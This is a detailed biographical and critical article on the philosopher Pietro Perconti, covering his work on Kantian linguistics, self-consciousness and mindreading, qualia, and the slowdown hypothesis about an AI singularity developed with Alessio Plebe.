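# Pietro Perconti: career and work in philosophy of mind, cognitive science and artificial intelligence

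## Education, posts and teaching

Pietro Perconti (born in Milan in 1968) is an Italian philosopher of mind who has taught at the University of Messina, in Sicily, since 2001. He began as a historian of German philosophy of language. In the early 2000s he turned to how people understand their own minds and other people's, the subject of *Autocoscienza* (2008), his book on self-consciousness. Since about 2010 he has also written on artificial intelligence, mostly with his Messina colleague Alessio Plebe.

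Philosophy of language studies how words and sentences come to mean something, and how they relate to thought and the world. Philosophy of mind examines what minds are, and how thoughts, feelings and consciousness fit into physical nature. Cognitive science uses the methods of psychology, neuroscience, linguistics and computing to study abilities such as perception, memory, reasoning and speech. The borders between these fields are partly a matter of opinion. In a summary of his textbook *Filosofia della mente* (2017), Perconti counts philosophy of mind as part of cognitive science. The book starts with what the mind is, then covers how it works and how anyone could know, and ends with the practical uses of the subject.

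### Training in Palermo and Berlin

According to his curriculum vitae of May 2026, Perconti was an Erasmus exchange student at the Freie Universität Berlin in 1991 and graduated in philosophy from the University of Palermo in 1992, with full marks and honours. His degree thesis was on *Über die Aufgabe des Geschichtsschreibers* ("On the Historian's Task"), an essay by Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian scholar who held that language and thought depend on each other. Franco Lo Piparo advised him in Palermo and Jürgen Trabant in Berlin. The thesis title is "Reason and Language" in Italian but "Reason and History" in Perconti's English version, apparently by mistake. His 1995 article on the same essay has "Language and History" in its title.

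He then took a doctorate in philosophy of language, in a programme that Palermo shared with La Sapienza in Rome and the University of Calabria. His adviser was Lia Formigari of La Sapienza. In 1995 he reviewed her 1994 book on empiricist theories of signs and their encounter with Kant. His dissertation was on the *Darstellungslehre*, the doctrine of "external representation", in German thought between roughly 1770 and 1835. He dates the dissertation 1996 and the doctorate 1997.

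### *Darstellung* and *Kantian Linguistics*

*Darstellung* ordinarily means presentation or exhibition. Its counterpart is *Vorstellung*, a representation in the mind. Kant uses *Darstellung* in a rather technical sense, which his example of the triangle illustrates. The concept of a triangle covers every triangle, but any triangle someone pictures is either right-angled or not, so no picture can match the concept. Kant's solution is the schema, a rule that the imagination follows to produce suitable figures. Bernecker explains in *Reinholds linguistischer Schematismus* that Kant used *Darstellung* as the general name for pairing a concept with something sensible. A schema does this directly, while a symbol does it indirectly, by analogy, for ideas such as God or the soul that no experience could match.

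Kant left words out of this scheme. D'Agostino (2024), in *Forma, esibizione, soggettività*, a study of three early theorists of language, cites the passage in which Kant contrasts exhibition with mere "characterisms". These are signs that accompany a concept and help to recall it by association but contain nothing of the object. On that view, the word "triangle" is only a label and exhibits nothing.

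Perconti's *Kantian linguistics* (1999), a 170-page book that Laura Brownrigg translated into English, examines how Kant's successors responded to the gap he left. Kant had little interest in a theory of language, and Perconti maintains that there is no linguistics by Kant. Others built a family of theories of language on his philosophy, and historians had neglected the branch formed by Karl Leonhard Reinhold, Georg Michael Roth, August Ferdinand Bernhardi, Johann Severin Vater, Pölitz and Reinbeck. They all defined language as the *Darstellung* (exhibition) of inner *Vorstellungen* (representations) by means of articulate sounds, and so treated words as exhibiting representations rather than labelling them.

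Reinhold, on whom Perconti published an article in French in 1996, had perhaps the most ambitious reason for the move. Kant had divided knowledge between sensibility, which supplies objects, and understanding, which thinks them, and he relied on the schema to join the two. In Bernecker's reconstruction, Reinhold asked a prior question in 1816, namely what makes a mental image of an isosceles triangle an image of the concept *triangle*. Resemblance is not enough. A drawing of a man on a slope, to use Wittgenstein's much later example, could equally show him climbing up or sliding down. Reinhold's answer was that images get their content from words. Language can join sensibility and understanding because it involves both audible sounds or visible writing and concepts, judgments and inferences.

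Bernecker accepts about half of this. Pictures do not interpret themselves. But language can hardly be the only system that gives them content, because a child with no other such system could never learn a first language. Reinhold's repair also fits Kant only if Kant thought all perception of objects already involves concepts, and Kant scholars disagree about whether he did.

Roth arrived at the concept of *Darstellung* (exhibition) differently. In 1795 he published *Antihermes*, an attack on *Hermes* (1751) by the English grammarian James Harris, who had based universal grammar on Aristotle's categories. Roth complained that such grammars generalised from the languages people happened to know and lacked a pure concept of language. To supply one, he argued from the structure of the mind. He held that every representation has a matter, which is manifold, and a form, which unifies it, and that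 every exhibition must have the same two elements. He distinguished three kinds of exhibition by what they convey: images convey representations of outer sense, music conveys representations of inner sense, and language conveys thoughts.

The most detailed criticism of *Kantian Linguistics* concerns its reading of Roth. Roth defined exhibition as the operation that communicates (*mitteilt*) a representation to an object. Perconti took this operation to reconnect mind and world, so that mental content "is referred to external things" through image, music or language. D'Agostino calls the book excellent and says it captures a great many crucial points in Roth, but raises two objections. The first is that *mitteilen* does not mean "refer". The second is that the theory of *Vorstellung* (inner representation) should already explain how a thought is about something outside itself. If exhibition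 has to explain this, the theory leaves out the main thing it was meant to explain. On D'Agostino's reading, Roth assumes that thoughts are about things and asks how a sound, which is only another object, can come to express a thought.

The first objection may partly concern the translator's English. The second does not depend on the verb, and Roth's own remark that articulate sound could convey no thought without a prior operation of this kind supports it. But D'Agostino concedes that Roth never made clear what the "communication" consists in, which leaves some room for Perconti's reading. D'Agostino also suspects Perconti of conflating exhibition with Kant's schematism. That would be an understandable slip, since Perconti was also working on Reinhold at the time, and for Reinhold language takes over part of the schema's function.

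The members of the group also disagreed among themselves. Vater, whom Perconti places in it, complained that Roth did not properly account for the speaker, who has to want to express a thought and choose a sign for it. Their shared formula is therefore weaker evidence of a school than it may seem, though it does point to a common problem.

The book had a modest but international reception in its field. M. Gagliano reviewed it in *Versus* in 1999. Saint-Gérand's two-page *Review of Perconti, Pietro, Kantian linguistics* appeared in *Histoire Épistémologie Langage* in 2001, and Detlef Thiel's five-page review appeared in *Kant-Studien* in 2004. Twenty-five years after the book's publication, D'Agostino still lists it among the few surveys of *Darstellung*, a concept he thinks lacks a full history.

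### Posts and a change of title

Perconti held a postdoctoral fellowship in philosophy of language at Palermo from 1999 to 2001. Messina appointed him tenured lecturer in theoretical philosophy in 2001 and associate professor of philosophy of language in 2003. He became a full professor there in 2010.

The name of Perconti's chair has since changed. In June 2021 he gave his position as full professor of philosophy of language, and his CV of May 2022 lists the same title, starting in 2010. By May 2026 he was full professor of philosophy of mind, though no starting date is given. The new title fits his earlier work. He had taught philosophy of mind from his first year at Messina, while his course in philosophy of language ended in 2008. His publications had shifted even earlier, with a paper in 2000 on indexicals (expressions such as "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them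 and where) and the languages of animals, a chapter in 2001 on the loss of words in aphasia, and a book in 2003, *Leggere le menti*, on mindreading, the everyday attribution of beliefs and aims to other people.

Perconti's research projects funded by the Italian ministry show the same shift. In 2002 he belonged to the Messina team of a project on phonetic data for the Linguistic Atlas of Sicily. In 2007 he coordinated the Messina unit of a project on "naturalising" the mental, which means explaining minds in terms continuous with natural science. In 2022 he coordinated the Messina unit of ALTEREGO, a project on software surrogates that emulate intentionality and awareness when people communicate at a distance.

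He still has a role in the older discipline as chair of the 2023–2026 national commission that assesses candidates in the sector of aesthetics and the philosophy and theory of languages for the Italian scientific qualification, which is required for professorships.

### Teaching

Most of Perconti's students at Messina have come from two programmes, the degree in communication sciences and the master's degree in cognitive science, which he directed from 2007 to 2013. The courses and years below come from Perconti's own list.

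| Course | Students | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of mind | Communication sciences; master's in cognitive science | 2001–2026 |
| Theory of languages | Communication sciences | 2001–2019 |
| Philosophy of language | Communication sciences | 2003–2008 |
| Philosophy of mind and ethology of language | Master's in cognitive science | 2003–2018 |
| Semiotics | Communication sciences | 2006–2007 |
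| Communication skills | Medicine and surgery | 2018–2023 |
| Psychopathology of language | Master's in cognitive science | 2024–2025 |

Ethology is the study of animal behaviour, so the joint course of 2003–2018 compared human language with the signals of other species. Perconti had also made this comparison in a 2002 article on how far each depends on context. The course for medical students was the only one he gave outside the humanities and cognitive science. He taught it in English, and since 2021–22 he has also taught philosophy of mind to the master's students in English.

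He was on sabbatical in 2023–24. In April and May 2026 he spent just under four weeks as a visiting professor in the Italian studies department of Hanoi University, as part of an international mobility project on sustainable education. He has supervised or examined doctoral theses at Messina and at seven other Italian institutions, including Roma Tre, Siena, Turin and the San Raffaele university in Milan.

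### University offices and learned societies

Perconti spent much of his time after 2007 on administration. He sat on the University of Messina's board of directors until 2010 and was deputy vice-chancellor for teaching and education from 2013 to 2018. From October 2018 to 2023 he headed COSPECS, the department that covers cognitive science, psychology, education and cultural studies, a post he calls "dean" in English.

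Outside the university, he served on the executive committee of the Italian Society of Philosophy of Language from 2011 to 2013. He was on the governing board of the Italian Society of Cognitive Science (AISC) from 2014 to 2019, and again from 2022, though the two earlier CVs give 2013 as the start of his first term. He was vice-president of the Italian Society for Analytic Philosophy from 2021 to 2023, and has been on the executive committee of the Consulta Italiana di Filosofia since 2019. He was local organiser of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's 2014 annual meeting in Noto, Sicily, and organised AISC meetings in Palermo, Messina and Noto between 2015 and 2021.

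Perconti was scientific director of the Festival of Philosophies in Palermo from 2022 to 2024, and he writes for newspapers including *Il Manifesto*, *Avvenire* and *Domani*. By his own count, he has produced more than a hundred articles and books in five languages and given invited lectures at nearly a hundred universities and research institutes.

### Conferences on consciousness

In the 2020s, the events Perconti organised were mainly about consciousness. He organised the May 2023 meeting of the conference series The Science of Consciousness in Taormina, Sicily, with Antonio Chella of the University of Palermo, Riccardo Manzotti of IULM in Milan, Stuart Hameroff of the University of Arizona and Harald Atmanspacher of ETH Zürich. His CV of June 2021 had already listed the Taormina conference, for 31 May to 6 June of that year.

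Perconti also describes himself as a co-founder of the International Center for Consciousness Studies. The centre's website is named after what philosophers call the "hard problem", the question of why brain processes are accompanied by subjective experience.

A summer school, "The Metaphysics of Uploading", followed in Palermo from 27 July to 2 August 2023. Uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer. The metaphysical question is whether the result would be that person or a copy with the same memories. Perconti shared the lecturing with Eric Olson of the University of Sheffield.

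## His account of self-consciousness

Self-consciousness is the capacity to think of oneself as oneself and to attribute mental states to oneself. Perconti holds that conceptual self-awareness, which lets someone think "I was jealous" or "I still believe her", is a by-product of the ability to understand other people. This reverses the order in the tradition that goes back to Descartes, in which each person first knows her own mind directly and then uses it as a guide to everyone else's. Perconti worked towards his position over about two decades and restated it in a 2026 article, "Rethinking subjectivity: The social roots of consciousness".

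### The books and the priority of mindreading

Perconti wrote a book about other minds before he wrote one about the self. *Leggere le menti* (2003, "Reading Minds") is about mindreading, which includes attributing mental states to oneself. In 2004 he published a chapter on language and self-consciousness, and in 2005 an article on philosophy's place in cognitive science that used self-consciousness as its test case.

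Perconti's 2008 book *Autocoscienza* gave a rather deflating picture of the self-conscious person. According to Perconti, people are less free than they suppose because countless automatic processes throughout the brain guide what they do. They also share some aspects of self-consciousness with other species. In 2010, the journal *APhEx* published a twelve-page critical review of the book, Signoriello's *Pietro Perconti, L'autocoscienza*.

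Building on the social theory of that book, Perconti (2011), in *Coscienza*, divided self-awareness into two abilities, self-recognition and reflexive reasoning. A woman uses the first when she picks herself out in a photograph, and the second when she thinks over the choices she has made in life. Since 1970 psychologists have tested self-recognition in animals and infants by putting a mark on the body that only a mirror reveals, and watching whether the subject uses the mirror to find it. Chimpanzees can do this, which fits the claim that humans are not the only animals with some self-consciousness. Nobody has a comparable test for reflexive reasoning in a creature that cannot talk.

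The German philosopher Ernst Tugendhat thought that self-awareness needs language. Perconti agrees only in part. He cites Roger Sperry's experiments on split-brain patients, whose cerebral hemispheres had been surgically disconnected, as evidence that a basic level of consciousness needs no language. But he holds that people cannot behave responsibly until they can have first-person beliefs about themselves. The Italian word *coscienza* covers both awareness and moral conscience, and Perconti asks whether people are free because they are conscious or conscious because they are free. He recommends studying why people regard one another as free rather than whether freedom exists.

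By 2020 Perconti distinguished the "self-consciousness priority account", on which self-consciousness evolved before mindreading, from the "mindreading priority account", on which mindreading evolved first. In *Moderate Mindreading Priority*, Perconti (2020) notes that common sense treats self-consciousness as the summit of human cognition, and that this makes people feel special. He doubts that this feeling has much bearing on how nature works.

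These are claims about evolution, and the order in which children acquire the two abilities is a separate matter. Bogdan (2015), in *Why Self-Ascriptions Are Difficult and Develop Late*, distinguishes three views of that order. Many philosophers think that children understand their own minds first. Most developmental psychologists think that children come to understand themselves and others at about the same time, using the same abilities. Bogdan himself thinks that they understand others first, which supports Perconti. But he also argues that self-understanding depends on abilities that develop later than those for understanding others, and independently of them. If so, self-understanding is more than mindreading turned inward, and "by-product" is too weak a word for it.

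### First-person beliefs and action

Philosophers call the first-person beliefs that Perconti ties to responsibility *de se* beliefs, from the Latin for "about oneself". The best-known example comes from the American philosopher John Perry, who in 1979 described following a trail of sugar around a tall supermarket counter in search of the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with every circuit, until Perry realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch. He then stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart.

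Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. That belief was true and was about him, but he stopped only when he came to believe something new. In *The Problem of De Se Attitudes*, Feit and Capone (2013) consider what the new belief could have been. Suppose he came to believe that the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi was making a mess. That would explain his behaviour only if he also believed that *he* was that philosopher, which brings the first person back in. A belief that picks him out directly, without a description, doesn't explain it either. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter, in which he sees a man with a leaking sack, points, and thinks "he is making a mess". He is pointing at himself, but he still continues the chase. Apparently, only the thought "I am making a mess" can explain why he stopped.

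In his essay for the volume that Feit and Capone introduce, Perconti concludes from such cases that only first-person beliefs can truly motivate. He starts by separating a belief's motivational force from its causal role in behaviour. Perry's original belief affected his behaviour, since it sent him round the counter. Motivation, for Perconti, concerns the justifications people have for their actions, and he calls it "in a certain way" a linguistic matter. A belief that isn't first-person has to become so before it can motivate. Perry's belief about the unknown shopper would presumably have to lead to something like "I should tell him".

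Perconti then argues that "I" gets its reference from the body. In his account, the brain represents its own body directly, from a first-person perspective, and can do so without a concept of self and without attributing any property to oneself. The word "I" is the linguistic counterpart of that process.

Because the argument ties motivation to justification, and justification to language, it has the awkward consequence that a hungry dog's beliefs can cause it to walk to its bowl but cannot motivate it in Perconti's sense. He can accept this, but then he is using "motivation" in a narrower sense than usual, and his claim that only first-person beliefs have it is less surprising.

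Two other contributors to the volume deny that *de se* beliefs pose a special problem. Michael Devitt blames the puzzle on the assumption that believing something means standing in a relation to an abstract proposition. He argues that if the objects of thought are representations in the head, first-person thoughts are no more troublesome than others. Igor Douven keeps the propositions and explains the difference by the kinds of evidence that justify the two sorts of belief report. Neither proposal directly refutes Perconti, whose claim concerns action more than content. But whether *de se* beliefs have any special connection to action is also in question, and Ninan (2019) examines the issue in *De Se Attitudes and Action*.

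The essay may also explain why Perconti limits his later thesis to *conceptual* self-awareness. A brain that represents its own body without a self-concept has a sense of self that does not depend on understanding other people.

### "Rethinking subjectivity" (2026)

The 2026 article combines this thesis with two theories from cognitive science, one about how people attribute mental states and one about how the brain divides its work.

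Until the mid-1980s most researchers on mindreading held some version of the "theory theory", the view that people understand one another by applying a body of psychological knowledge, much as a scientist applies a theory. In 1986 Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed simulation theory, the view that we understand other minds by re-creating their states in our own. To guess what a chess opponent will do, for example, we imagine ourselves in her position and ask what we would play. Most researchers now think people do both.

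Perconti also uses a dual-process account, which divides thinking into fast, automatic processes (System 1) and slow, controlled ones (System 2). He applies this division to mindreading and describes both levels as forms of simulation. Marraffa and Meini (2026) quote his definitions in *Commentary on P. Perconti, "Rethinking Subjectivity"*. System 1 mindreading is "a low-level simulation process" that identifies the aim of an action. It is implicit and carried out largely by the brain's mirror system, the cells that respond both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. System 2 mindreading is a "high-level simulation activity of projection", which includes taking a point of view other than one's own and imagining how things might have been.

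According to Perconti, people use both System 1 and System 2 to understand others. When a man at the next table reaches for a glass, an onlooker uses System 1 to see, without thinking about it, that he means to pick it up. If a waiter has switched the glasses while the man was looking away, she needs System 2 to understand that he thinks this one is his, because she has to set aside what she knows and consider his point of view. Perconti sees conceptual self-awareness as a by-product of these social abilities, so evolution did not need to produce it for its own sake.

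### Marraffa and Meini's objections

Massimo Marraffa of Roma Tre and Cristina Meini of the University of Eastern Piedmont fully accept the main thesis but think Perconti has given it the wrong foundation.

Marraffa and Meini first doubt that the mirror system provides any understanding. They think it can at best produce emotional contagion, as when one baby's crying sets off another's. In their view, a response becomes empathic only after other cognitive processes have acted on it, and by then it is part of high-level mindreading. They conclude that the lower level is not distinct from the upper one. This is a fair challenge to theories of empathy, but it does not fully address Perconti's definition, which refers to the aims of actions and not to feelings. To complete the objection, they would have to show that mirroring a movement falls short of grasping its aim in the same way that catching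 a mood falls short of empathy.

Marraffa and Meini also reject the split between System 1 and System 2. They doubt that evolution would build a second system when it could modify the first. The philosopher Keith Frankish answered this worry in 2009 by suggesting that System 2 is a layer of activity realised within System 1. But the features supposed to distinguish the systems still don't line up. Some intuitive processes are slow, some are open to control, and some meet the highest standards of reasoning. Reflection can rely on rules of thumb, and on some tasks it makes people do worse. Marraffa and Meini think it more likely that there is a single mindreading system, which takes more or less effort depending on what else it draws on, such as working memory. Perconti could probably concede this without much loss, because his thesis needs mindreading to come before conceptual self-awareness,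 and that can happen with one system as well as with two.

Their objection to "projection" is harder to answer, and they consider it more serious than their doubts about mirroring. They have in mind Alvin Goldman's version of simulation theory. To simulate someone in Goldman's way, I imagine being in her situation, notice what I would then think or feel, and attribute that state to her. The middle step requires me to recognise my own mental states, so my knowledge of her mind depends on knowledge of my own. This is the self-consciousness priority account that Perconti rejects. A simulationist could avoid the objection by denying that the middle step involves self-knowledge, but Perconti himself uses the word "projection", which suggests a process that starts in one's own mind and moves outwards.

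### Carruthers's alternative

Marraffa and Meini recommend a theory that avoids this difficulty, the "interpretive sensory-access" theory of the philosopher Peter Carruthers, whom Perconti also cites. It starts from the global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, including those for memory, planning and speech. Attention controls what gets broadcast, and in Carruthers's view it works only on sensory material, such as sights, sounds and mental images. Beliefs and decisions have no sensory format, so the brain never broadcasts them and they are never conscious.

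The mindreading system is one of those that receive the broadcasts. It evolved for understanding other individuals, which helped our ancestors compete and cooperate, and they began applying it to themselves only later. Because it is directed at others, it has no direct access to its owner's thoughts and has to infer them from behaviour, circumstances and any images in consciousness. A man who notices himself walking to the kitchen with a picture of cake in his mind concludes that he has decided to have some. He interprets himself as he would someone else, but with more evidence, because only he can see the picture.

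Carruthers's main evidence is confabulation. Social psychologists have often found people sincerely reporting thoughts they did not have, even when asked about very recent ones. Such mistakes would be hard to explain if people saw their own thoughts directly. People who instead interpret themselves should make the same kinds of mistakes they make about others, for instance when the behaviour they observe is misleading.

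This gives Perconti the priority he wants without relying on projection. *Mindreading and Introspection* (Marraffa 2015) had already built on Carruthers's argument that mindreading comes first in both function and evolution. But accepting Carruthers's theory means accepting that nobody has ever consciously made a decision. The theory also covers only thoughts, and allows that people know their own sensations and images without interpretation.

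Marraffa and Meini also criticise Carruthers, who they say underrates emotion. Children learn to apply their social abilities to themselves through exchanges with parents and other caregivers. In an influential model by Peter Fonagy and colleagues, a child's earlier ability to detect other people's emotions enables it to recognise its own. Marraffa and Meini also want the study of self-consciousness to include psychological defences, a topic of Freud's. They add in their abstract that social interaction cannot fully explain conceptual self-consciousness, which seems to qualify their initial agreement.

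The same issue of *Epistemology & Philosophy of Science* has commentaries by Frankish, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Artem Besedin and Evgeny Loginov, followed by Perconti's reply, so the criticisms above are only one side of the exchange.

### A study of fiction and social cognition

Perconti has also worked with psychologists to test whether readers of literary fiction understand other people better than readers of popular fiction do (Castano, Martingano and Perconti, 2020, *The effect of exposure to fiction on attributional complexity*). The researchers expected that they would, because literary novels leave more for the reader to infer about what the characters think and feel. The study was correlational, despite the word "effect" in its title. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small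 tasks. The final sample was 493 people, 63% of them women, with an average age of about 35.

To estimate what people had read, the researchers showed them a list of names and asked which were authors. The list included invented names to discourage guessing. Participants then completed several tests:

- Attributional complexity is a liking for complex explanations of human behaviour. A 28-item questionnaire measured it.
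- For "mind accuracy", participants looked at 36 photographs of eyes and chose the word that best described each person's mental state.
- For "social accuracy", they read 20 statements, such as "I like to read newspaper articles on crime", and estimated how many people would agree with each.
- Their answers to the same statements gave two scores for egocentric bias, the tendency to assume that others think as one does oneself.

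The table gives standardised coefficients. A value of 0.37 means that a person one standard deviation higher in exposure to that kind of fiction tended to score 0.37 standard deviations higher on the test, with exposure to the other kind held constant.

| Measure | Literary fiction | Popular fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Attributional complexity | 0.37 | −0.17 |
| Mind accuracy | 0.27 | −0.01 (not significant) |
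| Social accuracy | 0.24 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Egocentric bias, two scores | −0.11 and −0.12 (not significant) | −0.06 and −0.03 (not significant) |

The link between literary fiction and lower egocentric bias became significant only when the researchers controlled for education and gender and excluded non-native English speakers, an analysis they had not registered. Castano and colleagues warn against strong causal conclusions. Reading literary novels may sharpen social understanding, but people who already enjoy puzzling over others may also choose such novels. Recognising a novelist's name is also only indirect evidence of having read the novels.

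The findings fit the idea that people use controlled mindreading when they take up a character's point of view. They do not test Perconti's central claim, since nobody measured how well the participants understood themselves. If self-awareness is a by-product of social understanding, keen readers of literary fiction might be expected to understand themselves better too. A follow-up that Perconti co-authored, *Exposure to Literary Fiction Is Associated With Lower Psychological Essentialism* (2021), again examined how people perceive others, this time through essentialism, the belief that people have a fixed underlying nature that makes them what they are.

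### Qualia

Perconti's theory of self-consciousness leaves the hard problem of subjective experience open. Philosophers use the term "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels. Daniel Dennett's essay *Quining Qualia* (1988) introduces them with the example of a glass of milk at sunset, where the particular way the glass looks to you is the quale of your visual experience.

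In *Coscienza*, Perconti tried to make part of this subject open to scientific study by distinguishing private from public qualia. Private qualia depend on a person's own history and particular relationships with others. The taste of a cake that someone's grandmother used to bake might be an example. Public qualia are those that people share. He thought that only public qualia could be studied empirically, by finding out how the functional organisation of the mind and brain regulates a given sensory experience. He and Plebe had proposed a test for qualia in machines the year before.

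The distinction gives researchers something to study but leaves the most puzzling part of the problem unsolved. People who think that experience resists scientific explanation are thinking mainly of what Perconti calls private qualia, which he considers beyond the reach of science.

More recently he seems to have moved towards a more radical view. In May 2026 Perconti listed a paper with Riccardo Manzotti, "Quining Qualia again. Ten Reasons", as forthcoming in *Frontiers in Psychology*. Dennett jokingly used the verb "quine", from the name of the philosopher W. V. Quine, to mean resolutely denying that something exists or matters. He quined qualia, understood as private, indescribable properties that each person knows directly. Judging by the title, Perconti and Manzotti now agree with him. The change from 2011 may be smaller than it looks, because a quale that other people share and an experimenter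 can study already lacks the privacy that Dennett was attacking.

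## Work with Alessio Plebe on the singularity

Perconti came to artificial intelligence through his work on consciousness. In 2009 he gave a conference paper on private and public qualia, whose title also mentioned "robots that imitate the brain". From 2010 he wrote about machines mostly with Alessio Plebe. In 2011 the two proposed the slowdown hypothesis, the claim that the recent history of AI and neuroscience is evidence against a singularity. A singularity is a hypothetical point at which self-improving machines quickly come to far exceed human intelligence.

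### Plebe, qualia and common sense

According to the bookseller Abbey's, Plebe took a degree in electronic engineering in Rome in 1981 and a doctorate in philosophy of language in Palermo in 2004. He is now full professor of philosophy of science at Messina. He builds neural models, computer simulations of how networks of brain cells might carry out a task, and has modelled visual object recognition, early language learning and moral behaviour. Perconti brought philosophy of mind and a theory of how people understand one another to their joint work.

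Plebe and Perconti wrote their first joint paper on machines, "Qualia Turing Test", for a symposium in Leicester in spring 2010. The call for papers, AISB's *Towards a Comprehensive Intelligence Test (TCIT)* (2009), invited researchers to reconsider Alan Turing's test sixty years after he published it. In Turing's test, an interrogator converses with a machine and a person without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. Turing meant this to replace the question of whether machines can think. Plebe and Perconti wanted a test for the "phenomenal mind", the part of the mind that consists of felt experience.

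Conversation alone is poor evidence that a machine has experiences. A machine might describe the taste of coffee convincingly because it has learned how people describe it. Perconti's notion of public qualia suggests that a tester could instead look in the machine for the functional organisation that regulates the same experience in people. But finding it would persuade only someone who already accepts that the organisation is enough for the experience.

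Perconti and Plebe also supported a follow-up meeting. Müller and Ayesh (2012) list them among its backers in *Revisiting Turing and his Test*, whose subtitle includes the word "qualia".

Perconti meanwhile approached conscious machines through the study of common sense. *Two Kinds of Common Sense Knowledge* (Perconti 2013) divides common sense into two levels. The superficial level consists of beliefs and judgments, which can be true or false and vary between cultures. The deep level consists of practical know-how, adaptive behaviour and metaphors rooted in the body. It changes slowly because it depends more on human biology than on convention. The belief that guests should be offered coffee would be superficial, and knowing how to carry a full cup across a room would be deep.

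Perconti thinks this difference constrains the design of conscious machines, which he says should be based on a reliable model of common sense. A long list of facts would cover only the superficial level of common sense. The argument shows that a machine without a human body would lack much of what people take for granted, but not that it could have no consciousness at all. He developed his views on common sense and the science of the mind in his book *La prova del budino* (2015, "The Proof of the Pudding").

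### The slowdown hypothesis

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a singularity in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity would also design better machines. Those would design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

In *The slowdown hypothesis*, an extended abstract for the chapter they published the next year, Plebe and Perconti (2011) accept that neuroscience leaves open the possibility of human-like machines. They find none of the philosophical objections compelling, including John Searle's argument that following rules for symbols is not the same as understanding them and Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of attempts to reduce human expertise to rules. They are doubtful about what happens next because, in their view, each success in simulating part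 of the mind has also revealed how much more there was to simulate. They admit that they have no "knockdown argument" that this must continue.

Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays for and against the idea, placed the full chapter in a part headed "Skepticism". It begins with a simple mathematical model. Intelligence consists of separate processes, and a machine has a score *b* on each, from 0 for complete incompetence to 1 for full intelligence. The machine's distance from full intelligence is the sum of its shortfalls:

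D = Σ (1 − b)

Research steadily reduces each shortfall, so with a fixed list of processes D would approach zero. But the list grows. Someone studying vision discovers that recognising faces needs its own explanation, and the new field starts with a shortfall of 1. In the model, a fraction φ of the processes spawn a new one every T years, and the total number grows by a factor of 2φ each time. With φ at 0.6 and T at five years, one of the cases Plebe and Perconti plot, a single process becomes nearly forty in a century and D rises. (If the old processes all survive, the factor should be 1 + φ, so the formula understates the branching it is meant to describe.)

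The rise in D follows almost automatically from the assumptions. As long as the number of processes keeps growing by a fixed percentage, the total shortfall eventually grows, however quickly researchers master each process. Plebe and Perconti therefore add a more cautious version in which later processes matter less and the branching slows. In one example, the tenth process counts for about an eighth as much as the first. D then stays around 1 for a century, without approaching zero.

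It is less clear what D measures. Suppose, for illustration, that full intelligence takes ten processes and researchers know of one. They bring machines from zero to 0.9 on it, and in doing so discover two more, on which machines score zero. D has risen from 1 to 2.1, though no machine has become worse at anything. Measured against all ten processes, the distance has fallen from 10 to 9.1. Plebe and Perconti also give this second measure, but put it aside because nobody can list every process in advance. By that measure, machines never move further from intelligence in their model. The model explains rather well why early researchers were too optimistic, but discovering that a task is larger than expected does not mean that progress on it has slowed.

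### The evidence from vision and language

The argument therefore has to rely heavily on historical cases, of which artificial vision is the best developed. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered cells in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals, that respond to particular features such as the orientation of an edge. Researchers simulated these cells and expected human-like artificial vision to follow, but V1 turned out to do only a small and comparatively simple part of visual processing. Plebe and Perconti draw a tree of thirteen lines of research, from models of orientation in V1 to models of colour, motion, attention and faces. They concede that the choice of branches is largely subjective, and two of the models are Plebe's own.

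Their example from language is a small neural network that Jeffrey Elman built in 1990, which learned some grammar and meaning from a vocabulary of a few words. They thought no model in the following twenty years had achieved comparable results, and that small improvements had required much more complicated systems. They also cite the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 to describe the electrical signals of nerve cells. They considered these equations more important than any later mathematical model of the brain.

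Plebe and Perconti explain the pattern partly by how scientists simplify. Galileo could work out how balls roll down a slope because he ignored friction. Early AI researchers likewise ignored the body, emotions and social life, and treated intelligence as calculation by a single mind. Progress on that narrow subject accumulated quickly, and calculators soon outperformed the people who made them. The subject then widened to include emotional, social and moral intelligence, and research spread across more topics instead of building on earlier results. This is a good account of why the goal seemed to recede. But however psychologists define intelligence, a machine could still become dangerous or transformative by excelling at the narrow kind.

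In the 2011 abstract, Plebe and Perconti present consciousness as a further difficulty. They argue that human-like intelligence requires understanding others, and that this requires an "inner space" of reflection from which to imagine their minds. A reader objected in a comment that consciousness could not make the task harder. If intelligence requires consciousness, anyone who builds intelligence will have built both, and if not, they can leave consciousness out. The objection is right about the task itself, but people may still underestimate a task because they have overlooked part of it.

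The passage is also hard to reconcile with Perconti's later theory of self-consciousness, because it seems to put self-reflection before sophisticated mindreading. Marraffa and Meini found the same difficulty in his 2026 article. The 2012 chapter says more briefly that human intelligence is social and requires some kind of consciousness.

### Machines that design machines

An obvious objection is that a singularity doesn't need general intelligence, because a machine that was good only at designing algorithms could start the process. The chapter responds that no artificial system had ever designed a new algorithm, and that programs for "automatic programming" only helped people write code.

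Plebe and Perconti were also unimpressed by the most famous successes of the time, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and its quiz-playing system Watson. They mistakenly described Deep Blue as a machine for searching a database of about 700,000 grandmaster games, when it won mainly by looking ahead through huge numbers of possible moves. More generally, they argued that neither system was a step towards general intelligence, because neither worked like a brain. They preferred IBM's project to build chips that imitate neurons, but expected slow progress because nobody knew what the brain's circuits were computing.

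### Yudkowsky's reply

Eden and colleagues printed a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, directly after the chapter. He reads the slowdown hypothesis as a claim that increasing effort produces diminishing gains in intelligence, and he argues that history contradicts it. Evolution took far less time to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to modern humans than it had taken to get from the first brains to *Australopithecus*. Technology has also tended to produce increasing results from roughly constant inputs.

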